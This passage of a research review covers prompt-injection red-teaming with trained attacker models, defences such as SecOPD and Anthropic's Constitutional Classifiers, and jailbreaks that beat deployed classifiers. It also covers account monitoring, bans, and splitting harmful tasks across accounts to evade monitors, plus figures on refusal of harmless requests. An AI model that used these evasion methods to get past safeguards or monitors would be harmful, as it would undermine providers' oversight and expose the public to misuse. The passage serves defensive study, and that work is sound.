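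A smaller experiment compared self-play to training against attackers whose weights stayed fixed. Defenders improved fastest and ended up most robust when the attacker was learning too.

In a copy of a public prompt-injection competition, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. Part of its lead came from being able to test drafts on the target. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the humans without that access and much better with it. The researchers add that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red wouldn't try. After practising on a simulated copy of an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office, GPT-Red also got the real machine to sell an item worth more than $100 for 50 cents.

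OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks. The results vary widely with the test:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Human attacks from the public competition | no real successes |
| Direct injections by GPT-Red, in the user's own message | 0.05% of attempts succeeded (Sol) |
| Indirect injections by GPT-Red, in material the model reads | under 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks and kinds of task held out of training | the model resisted between just over 50% and 89% |

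The last row reports the hardest test, which is probably also the most informative. Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. They also held out some datasets and all agentic coding tasks. Scoring errors keep any model below 100%, so the true figures may be somewhat better. Even so, the model failed almost half the time on the test where it did worst.

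The difference between GPT-Red's 84% success rate and its newer rates of under 4% doesn't show how much training helped, because the rates are calculated differently. The 84% is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded. The newer rates, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), are the number of successes divided by the number of queries to the target. If GPT-Red made 25 queries in every scenario and succeeded with one of them, its rate would be 4% even though it had broken every scenario. The paper has better evidence of progress. It applies one measure to every model since GPT-5.3 and finds a steady decline in GPT-Red's success.

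The improvement also seems limited to the attacks GPT-Red practised. Wallace and colleagues say GPT-Red has had less training on jailbreaks, multi-turn attacks and attacks using images. In the system card's test of multi-turn jailbreaks, which excludes external safeguards, Sol was about as robust as GPT-5.5.

### How did a 4-billion-parameter attacker get through?

Yin and colleagues later trained their small attacker against two of the three GPT-5.6 models and got much higher success rates than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI's figures for each model, as given in TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), are in the first column:

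| Target model | GPT-Red, per attempt | 4B attacker, per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Luna | 2.94% | 69.6% |
| Terra | 3.32% | 18.3% |
| Sol | 3.77% | 2.9% |

The models rank in the opposite order on the two tests. Luna did best against GPT-Red, by a small margin, and worst by far against the small attacker. This would be very odd if both tests measured a general ability to resist injection.

The number of attempts explains some of the apparent conflict. Yin and colleagues' headline rates of 93.8% for Luna and 45.0% for Terra allow ten attempts at each case, whereas OpenAI's rates are averages over single attempts. But at OpenAI's rates, ten attempts per scenario would break at most 29% of scenarios for Luna and 33% for Terra, even if every success came in a different scenario. This leaves a modest gap for Terra and a much larger one for Luna. OpenAI's count also seems to include GPT-Red's drafts,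 which would make GPT-Red's finished attacks look weaker than they were.

Differences between model versions probably matter less. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card supplement, describes new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while other products kept the July versions. The two studies may therefore have tested different versions of Luna. But the update didn't include Terra, so it can't explain the difference in Terra's results. Reasoning effort doesn't explain that difference either. OpenAI tested its models at roughly high effort and Yin and colleagues mostly at medium, but raising Terra's effort to high hardly lowered the small attacker's success rate.

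The choice of tasks matters much more. On AgentDojo, the small attacker succeeded against Terra on only 3.4% of attempts in office tasks, almost the same rate as GPT-Red's, but on 57.1% of attempts in chat workspace tasks. A different mix of tasks could therefore explain the whole gap on Terra. This explanation is less convincing for Luna, where an attacker trained on that model succeeded on at least 32.6% of attempts in every part of AgentDojo.

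The most important difference is probably which side trained last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The small attacker, by contrast, trained on the finished Luna and Terra. Before it trained on Terra, it succeeded on 1.9% of attempts at the code-repository cases. Afterwards, it succeeded on 29.2% of attempts at the same cases. Against Sol, which it never trained on, its rate was 2.9%. Both attackers therefore had low success rates against GPT-5.6 models they hadn't trained on, and the small one became dangerous after practice. (This isn't a fixed rule, since the small attacker also succeeded on 21.4% of attempts against GPT-6-Luna without any practice.)

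The results don't contradict each other, because OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 against an attacker that had been used to train it, while Yin and colleagues used an attacker that had been trained against GPT-5.6. A determined outsider would be more likely to do the latter, so the higher rates are the better guide to the risk from trained attackers.

OpenAI's training still seems to have made attacks by small models harder. On AgentDojo, the untrained 4-billion-parameter model scored 0% against both Luna and Terra, and on AgentDyn, training it directly against either model didn't help. An attacker now needs either a suitable series of easier targets to train against or an attacker model that someone else has already trained.

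OpenAI could settle the rest of the question by running both attackers on the same versions of Luna, Terra and Sol, with the same scenarios, reasoning effort and number of final attempts, and reporting both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken. It would then train GPT-Red further against the frozen GPT-5.6 models and test it on new scenarios. If GPT-Red's success rate jumped, the low published figures would mostly mean that it had not been trained enough against those models. If the rate stayed under 4% while the small attacker kept succeeding on the same scenarios, the small attacker would have found weaknesses that GPT-Red can't find, and OpenAI would need a more varied set of attackers. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI hasn't released GPT-Red.

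### SecOPD, a defence built for trained attackers

A developer without OpenAI's budget might hope for a better training method instead of a bigger training run. *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness in earlier methods, which give one score to a whole response. Suppose a user asks for an explanation of biodiversity, and the source text contains a hidden instruction to add a sentence about winter. If the model explains biodiversity correctly and then adds the sentence, a single score doesn't indicate which part was wrong.

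SecOPD scores each token separately. The model in training reads the text with the injection and writes a response. A frozen copy of the original model reads the same text without the injection and calculates how likely it would have been to write each of those tokens. The score is

score = ln P(original model, clean text) − ln P(model in training, injected text)

If the model in training gives "winter" a probability of 0.5 and the original gives it 0.0001, the score is −8.5, and training makes that word much less likely. If they give "species" probabilities of 0.30 and 0.33, the score is about 0.1, and training barely changes that word's probability. The injection can't affect the original model's probabilities because that model's input doesn't include it.

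Peng and colleagues applied this and two older methods to Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They then used PISmith to train a new attacker against each version and gave it ten attempts at each test case:

| Defence | Success of fixed attacks | Success of trained attacker | Average score on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 97.9% | 88.1% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 28.9% | 94.0% | 88.5% |
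| Reinforcement learning with one score per response | 15.0% | 61.2% | 83.1% |
| SecOPD | 1.3% | 9.0% | 88.1% |

This was a much better test than most defences get, and SecOPD passed it with almost no loss of ability. Yin and colleagues then tested SecOPD against the attacker they had trained on Terra, which had no practice on SecOPD. The attacker succeeded on 49.0% of single attempts and in 87.1% of cases within ten attempts. A standard fixed attack on the same benchmark succeeded only 3.6% of the time, so a developer who ran only that attack would have thought the model was safe.

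The difference between 9.0% and 87.1% has at least two possible causes. Peng and colleagues trained SecOPD on ordinary text tasks and used the trained attacker only on such tasks. They tested a fixed attack on agents that use tools. Yin and colleagues used AgentDyn, where the model acts as an agent throughout, so the defence may not extend to those tasks.

Alternatively, the original attacker may have been too weak. It had to learn from scratch against a strong defence and rarely succeeded, while the Terra attacker had already learned on easier targets. Running the Terra attacker on the original text tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. Yin and colleagues' comparison also leaves out the undefended Qwen model, so it doesn't show how much protection SecOPD still provided.

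Peng and colleagues had warned that stronger attacks might break their model and said they didn't claim to have solved prompt injection. The practical lesson for testing a defence is to include attackers that have already succeeded against other strong models, as well as new ones trained from scratch.

### What does robustness training do to harmless requests?

The easiest way for a model to resist attacks is to refuse anything that looks like one. A model that refuses whenever it sees the word "password" will never reveal a password, but it also won't help someone who has a legitimate question about one. Guo and colleagues guarded against this by including harmless requests that look forbidden, such as a request for a password that the system has said isn't confidential. A refusal counted as a failure. They also trained a version of the model without these exercises:

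| | With the harmless lookalikes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 94.1% | 95.7% |
| Correct handling of harmless lookalikes | 95.0% | 83.1% |
| Helpfulness on sensitive topics | 77.3% | 61.3% |

Leaving them out raised robustness by 1.6 points but lowered helpfulness by 16. A developer who looked only at the first row would pick the worse model. The two aims do conflict, but in this case keeping them in was a very good trade for users.

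Even with the lookalikes, training still made GPT-5-mini worse on some measures. It did as well as before on science and maths questions, but its win rate against an older OpenAI model on realistic chat questions fell from 71% to 66%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. These losses are small, but they affect every user, including the vast majority who never encounter an attack.

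OpenAI reported in its July 2026 announcement of GPT-Red that GPT-5.6's normal capabilities were unaffected, and took this as a sign that the model's robustness didn't come from refusing legitimate requests. Rewarding defenders for finishing their original task should discourage such refusals, since a model that refuses the whole task gets no reward. However, the announcement gives no figures for refusals or capabilities, so outsiders can't judge the size of any side effects.

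Refusal isn't the only thing that can go wrong. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, the version trained with one score per response completed 82.5% of harmless agent tasks, down from 92.8%. SecOPD completed 90.7%, but it had some strange failures in maths. The researchers looked at 46 problems that the original model had solved and the SecOPD version hadn't. Only four of the failures came from bad reasoning. In 20 cases, the model had switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer, and in another ten it had stopped early. (The other 12 contained the right answer, which the scoring had missed.)

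SecOPD may also make attacks harder to notice. It trains the model to reason as if the injection weren't there, so the written reasoning contains no sign of it. A monitor that reads the reasoning to look for attacks would have less evidence to use.

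## Which safeguards around the model hold?

A company that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards beyond the model's training. It can use classifiers that read each exchange and block harmful ones, watch how customers behave over time, and decide who gets an account. These safeguards make attacks much harder, but they are less effective against attackers who can keep opening new accounts and against tasks in which no single request is harmful.

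### Small models as guards

Defenders can use small models too. Recognising a dangerous question is easier than answering it, so a classifier can flag requests about nerve agents without being able to explain how to make one. With enough examples, a developer can train a small model for this single task. The classifier also needs to be cheap to run because it processes every exchange.

In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2026) protected the open-weight model Qwen3 (14 billion parameters) with smaller open-weight models that checked the prompt and the reply, then ran three published attacks against each combination. Most of the purpose-built guard models did badly. The best guard was Gemma 2, a general model with 9 billion parameters, given only instructions and a few examples in its prompt. It beat ShieldGemma, a dedicated guard model fine-tuned from the same base. On ClearHarm,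 a set of unambiguously harmful requests, Gemma 2 cut the success rate of all three attacks to zero.

However, the researchers had set every guard to refuse 15% of harmless requests, which they acknowledge is too many for most products. The three attacks also weren't designed for layered defences. An attack designed for them succeeded on 71% of ClearHarm prompts, and a version developed entirely on a surrogate system succeeded on 33%. The stronger version relied on knowing which layer had blocked a prompt, so a provider could make that attack harder by returning the same refusal whichever layer blocks the prompt.

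### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented commercial system is Anthropic's, which Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers*. The "constitution" is a written list of what the classifiers should allow and forbid. Anthropic has a language model use this list to write thousands of harmful and harmless exchanges, some translated or reworded in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifiers on them. One classifier checks the prompt, and the other checks the reply as the model writes it. After each token, the second classifier estimates whether the whole reply will be harmful, so it can stop a reply before it is finished.

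For the practical version, Anthropic fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet they protected. In an automated test on chemical-weapons questions, the classifiers cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's announcement of the system. They increased the compute required by 23.7% and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations, a difference that was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000.

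The best-known human test used a different system. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all the requests in a dangerous field. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours on ten forbidden questions. Nobody found a method that got answers to all ten, even at half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six. But the system was a prototype that refused about 44% of Claude's ordinary traffic, too much for a commercial product, so the result is weak evidence about the practical version.

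The classifiers did worse in a public demonstration in February 2025. They held for five days against 339 participants, who spent about 3,700 hours in total trying to break them. In the last two days, four participants got through all eight questions, one with a jailbreak that Anthropic accepted as universal. Participants had help that real attackers wouldn't get, since an automatic grader told them whether each answer was detailed enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the test.

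Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because they work at nearly every step of a harmful project. If an attacker without one has an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each of ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model, which they call illustrative.

They also measured what each layer contributed on a sample of prompts from the human test, and nearly all the protection came from the classifiers. A model without safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, a safety-trained model to 14%, and a safety-trained model with both classifiers to 0.5%. The first two rates are low, probably because many participants had changed the questions so much that the answers no longer counted.

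### What changed in 2026

Checking the prompt and the reply separately left a gap. If a prompt sets up a code, a reply in that code can look harmless to a classifier that checks only the reply. The system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* closes much of this gap with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt.

That increased the computation needed for checking, so Anthropic split it into two stages. A linear probe reads the target's internal state during every exchange and sends the most suspicious 5.5% to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The final decision combines both scores. The probe adds very little computation because it reuses the internal state the target has already computed. For a target with 27 billion parameters, it would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need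 about 8 billion. The probe and the classifier also make different mistakes, so they catch more attacks together than either does alone.

| System | Computing cost, relative to the first | High-risk weaknesses found | Red-team queries | Refusals of real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
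| Two stages, no probe | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

A high-risk weakness here is an attack that got substantial answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

The savings in computing power are large and convincing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% of the computing power needed to run the model. The improvement in robustness is less certain because the counts are small. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 queries would have turned up 3.7 weaknesses on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Anthropic also advertises an 87% drop in refusals, but that is relative to the 0.38% figure from the 2025 paper. Compared with the older design in the table, the drop is about a third.

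Nobody in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

All of these classifiers screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A small model used to get a phishing email from the target would face whatever other safeguards the provider has, which these results don't measure.

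### Can an attacker learn to get past a classifier?

Transluce's trained attackers got harmful answers from several leading models, but safeguard classifiers blocked many of the attacks because the prompts plainly asked for harmful content. This doesn't show that the classifiers would stop an attacker trained against them.

An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning gains nothing by hiding its purpose from a classifier if its reward depends only on the target's answer. If a blocked exchange counts as a failure, training favours prompts that get past both the target and the classifier. A strict classifier might block every early attempt, leaving the attacker with no successes to learn from, but Yin and colleagues' curriculum got their small attacker past this cold-start problem with GPT-5.6.

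In February 2026, UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that an automated attack with black-box access had beaten two deployed classifiers. The attack took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifier, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against OpenAI's. The institute ran the attack on accounts exempt from bans.

The attack took months to develop, and a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it with the institute's help, so few people could have done this at the time. But it shows that a program making repeated attempts can defeat a classifier that has withstood thousands of hours of human effort. Zhu and colleagues found that most of their 28 jailbreaks rarely got past Anthropic's latest classifier, but the institute's attack still got past it, with little loss of the target model's ability.

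Each query costs a twentieth of a cent or less, which is too little to deter attackers. The attack's weakness is that it is easy to notice. Even if the classifier had flagged only one query in a hundred, the attack on Anthropic's system would have raised 6,600 flags. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* therefore recommends batch-level monitoring.

### Interrupting the attacker's loop

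An attacker who searches for a prompt, or trains a model to write prompts, has to get an account, send attempts, learn from the results and use what works. The provider can interfere at each step.

**Batch-level monitoring** works while the attacker is still sending attempts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) describe a monitor in which an inexpensive model scores each request for suspiciousness and a program groups it with similar earlier requests from any account. Once a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, another model reviews the most suspicious ones together and classifies whether they belong to an attack. The monitor added almost no delay to about 99% of requests.

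The researchers built the monitor to catch cyberattacks spread over many accounts. In a two-month test by red-teamers who had full access to it, the monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the red-teamers reused variants of the same prompt on different accounts. An attacker model that revises one prompt hundreds of times should leave a similar trail, but one trained to vary its prompts, as in PISmith, may be harder to detect.

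Adding up suspicion within a single conversation seems to work much less well. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) tested a monitor that does this on 6,000 conversations, 2,526 of which ended in a successful jailbreak. The monitor missed 88% of the successful jailbreaks, and 523 of its 829 alarms were false. In role-play attacks, each message is polite and fairly innocent, so the monitor had little suspicion to add up.

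**Bans** stop the attempts altogether, but the earlier arithmetic showed that they matter only if new accounts are hard to get. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) cites a case in which Anthropic found about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The accounts were used to collect a model's answers to train a copy, which is a different offence, but the case shows that a determined group can get accounts by the thousand.

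Khilar planted 50 coordinated accounts in real chat logs to test whether a provider could detect them from their queries alone. A monitor that compared accounts caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, while monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none. In those tests, the planted accounts made up 14% to 50% of all accounts. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector caught them reliably at an acceptable rate of false alarms. The monitor that compared accounts also raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when a harmless group ran a standard maths test from several accounts.

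Jailbreak attempts probably stand out more than the maths and coding questions in this study, so a provider may do better against them. Bans also become more useful once the provider has identified part of a group. Starting from 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method found nearly all the rest, although it was given the campaign's size and used thresholds that a real provider couldn't set in advance.

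**Rapid patching** is meant to stop a jailbreak prompt from working after the attack loop has produced it. After seeing a few examples of a new jailbreak, the provider can add them to the constitution's forbidden categories, generate similar ones and retrain the classifier. Anthropic notes that it could do this in real use, but its public demonstration didn't test patching because the classifiers stayed fixed.

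Both companies developed countermeasures after the institute told them about its attack. But the institute describes the attack as a general method that a single patch can't fix, and Zhu and colleagues' later result is consistent with that. Their test of the classifier wouldn't have measured account monitoring, though, which the countermeasures may include. Patching should therefore work well against a prompt that people copy from one another, but less well against an attacker model whose owner can retrain it on the patched system.

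**Identity checks** come first. They stop a banned attacker from returning under another name, and they let the provider look at all of one person's requests together. Nobody seems to have measured how much they reduce jailbreaks. The best evidence is indirect and comes from research on attacks that can't be recognised from any single request.

### When every request is harmless

An attacker with a small model can use a large one without jailbreaking it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt observe in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. The attacker gives the first part to the large model and the second to the small model, so the large model never receives a request it should refuse.

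In one experiment, the goal was a working program with a deliberate security flaw. The larger model, Claude 3 Opus, wrote a secure program, and the smaller one, Llama 2 70B, added the flaw. Together they succeeded in 43% of 300 cases. On its own, Llama 2 succeeded in about 3% at best, and Opus in none because it refused.

The most striking pair was Mistral 7B and Opus. Mistral 7B succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% of the time with help from Opus. GPT-4 judged all the programs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but it is still notable that such a small model doubled its success rate. Opus was right to give that help, since a model that refused to write secure programs would be useless.

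Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, tested this on harder material. They assembled 50 multiple-choice biology questions that safety-trained models refused and small models usually got wrong. Qwen2.5-7B then acted as the attacker, with up to twelve queries to the target for each question:

| Target model | Asked directly | PAIR | Task splitting |
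|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 13.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 35.3% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 46.0% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.0% | 82.0% |

The figures are shares of correct answers, some of which will be lucky guesses. Splitting helped most against GPT-5, which refused nearly everything when asked directly. It did slightly worse than PAIR against Gemini, which refused much less. So as safety training improves, attackers have more reason to split tasks instead of jailbreaking. Splitting lowered the score on questions the target was willing to answer anyway, so the gain comes from avoiding refusals rather than from asking more questions.

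### Can monitoring catch a split task?

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues also measured how well a classifier, Llama Guard, could recognise the pieces of split tasks. They used the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Llama Guard reached 0.71 on jailbreak prompts but only 0.60 on the pieces of split tasks. Training it on examples of the attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

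Tracking each user's history helped. The researchers kept up to 30 of a user's most suspicious prompts and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model read them together, which raised its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could weaken this safeguard by mixing in many harmless requests. They could also use several accounts, because the method needs to know which requests came from the same person.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built an attack of that kind to test their cross-account monitor. The open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity tasks by itself. It solved 37% to 40% of them when it directed GPT-5.2 agents that each received only a small, ordinary-looking part of the job. A standard monitor, which checked one agent's work at a time, caught only about a fifth of these attacks. The cross-account monitor caught them about 30% earlier than standard monitors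 did, before the most harmful stages. But its advantage shrank as the researchers added more harmless traffic, and they tested at most about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, far fewer than a large provider would have.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) designed *TwinGate* to work without any account information. They trained a small model to recognise pieces of the same harmful task even when the pieces look unrelated, such as a question about wiring and another about fertiliser. A second model, which they left unchanged, helps to avoid false alarms about harmless users interested in the same subject. The system detected more than 76% of harmful tasks it hadn't seen before, with false positives on fewer than 0.2% of requests. At 100 million requests a day, that rate could still mean nearly 200,000 false alarms.

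Four months later, Bowen Sun, who led that work, published a much more pessimistic study with other colleagues, *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). They prove that a provider can't tell from requests alone who will combine the answers. Suppose three unconnected accounts each ask one harmless question. They might belong to three strangers, or to one attacker who needs all three answers. The provider's records are the same in both cases, so even a perfect analysis can't determine which is true.

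The provider can still use statistical clues. If honest customers who ask such questions mostly have old accounts and attackers mostly have new ones, the provider can be stricter with new accounts. Without such a clue, it has to treat both groups alike. The tasks in the study need about four pieces each. If the provider is willing to refuse only 1% of honest requests for those pieces and can't tell the groups apart, it will also refuse only 1% of the attacker's, and the attacker will get all four on the first try about 96% of the time (0.99^4).

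Sun, Zhao and colleagues tested ten monitoring policies, including an adapted version of TwinGate, and allowed each to block at most 1% of harmless requests for the same functions and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded those limits. On kinds of task that were new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded by the second. In a separate test, an attacker that learned from which requests got through succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one that followed a fixed plan.

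The test was deliberately hard, since it included 11,393 harmless requests for exactly the functions the attacker needed. Real attacks may be easier to tell apart from harmless use, and the cross-account monitor's results suggest that some are. It makes sense to run such monitors, but not to rely on them when accounts are free and anonymous. Sun, Zhao and colleagues suggest reliable identity checks, a cost for each new identity, or control over how people use the answers. The first two also make bans more effective, though stronger identity checks reduce privacy and shut some people out.

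### Defences against each use of a small model

| Use of the small model | What the attacker needs | Main defences | How well they hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering the target's word choices | The target's token probabilities at every step | Withholding the probabilities; classifiers that read the finished text | Withholding them blocks the direct attack, though attackers may be able to recover some of them slowly |
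| Searching for prompts | Many attempts, and replies to learn from | Adversarial training, classifiers, batch-level monitoring and bans | Fairly well against a weak attacker with few accounts; less well if new accounts are easy to get |
| Specialising through training | Thousands of attempts during training, but few afterwards | Monitoring and bans during training; classifiers and further adversarial training afterwards | Poorly if the attacker trained on other models first, or against the finished defence |
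| Standing in for the target | No contact with the target until the prompt is ready | Classifiers and rapid patching | Mostly well, because prompts rarely transfer between developers, but there is no practice for the provider to notice |

An attacker who downloads an open-weight model faces none of these outer layers, but a company that hosts such a model can add them to its own copy.
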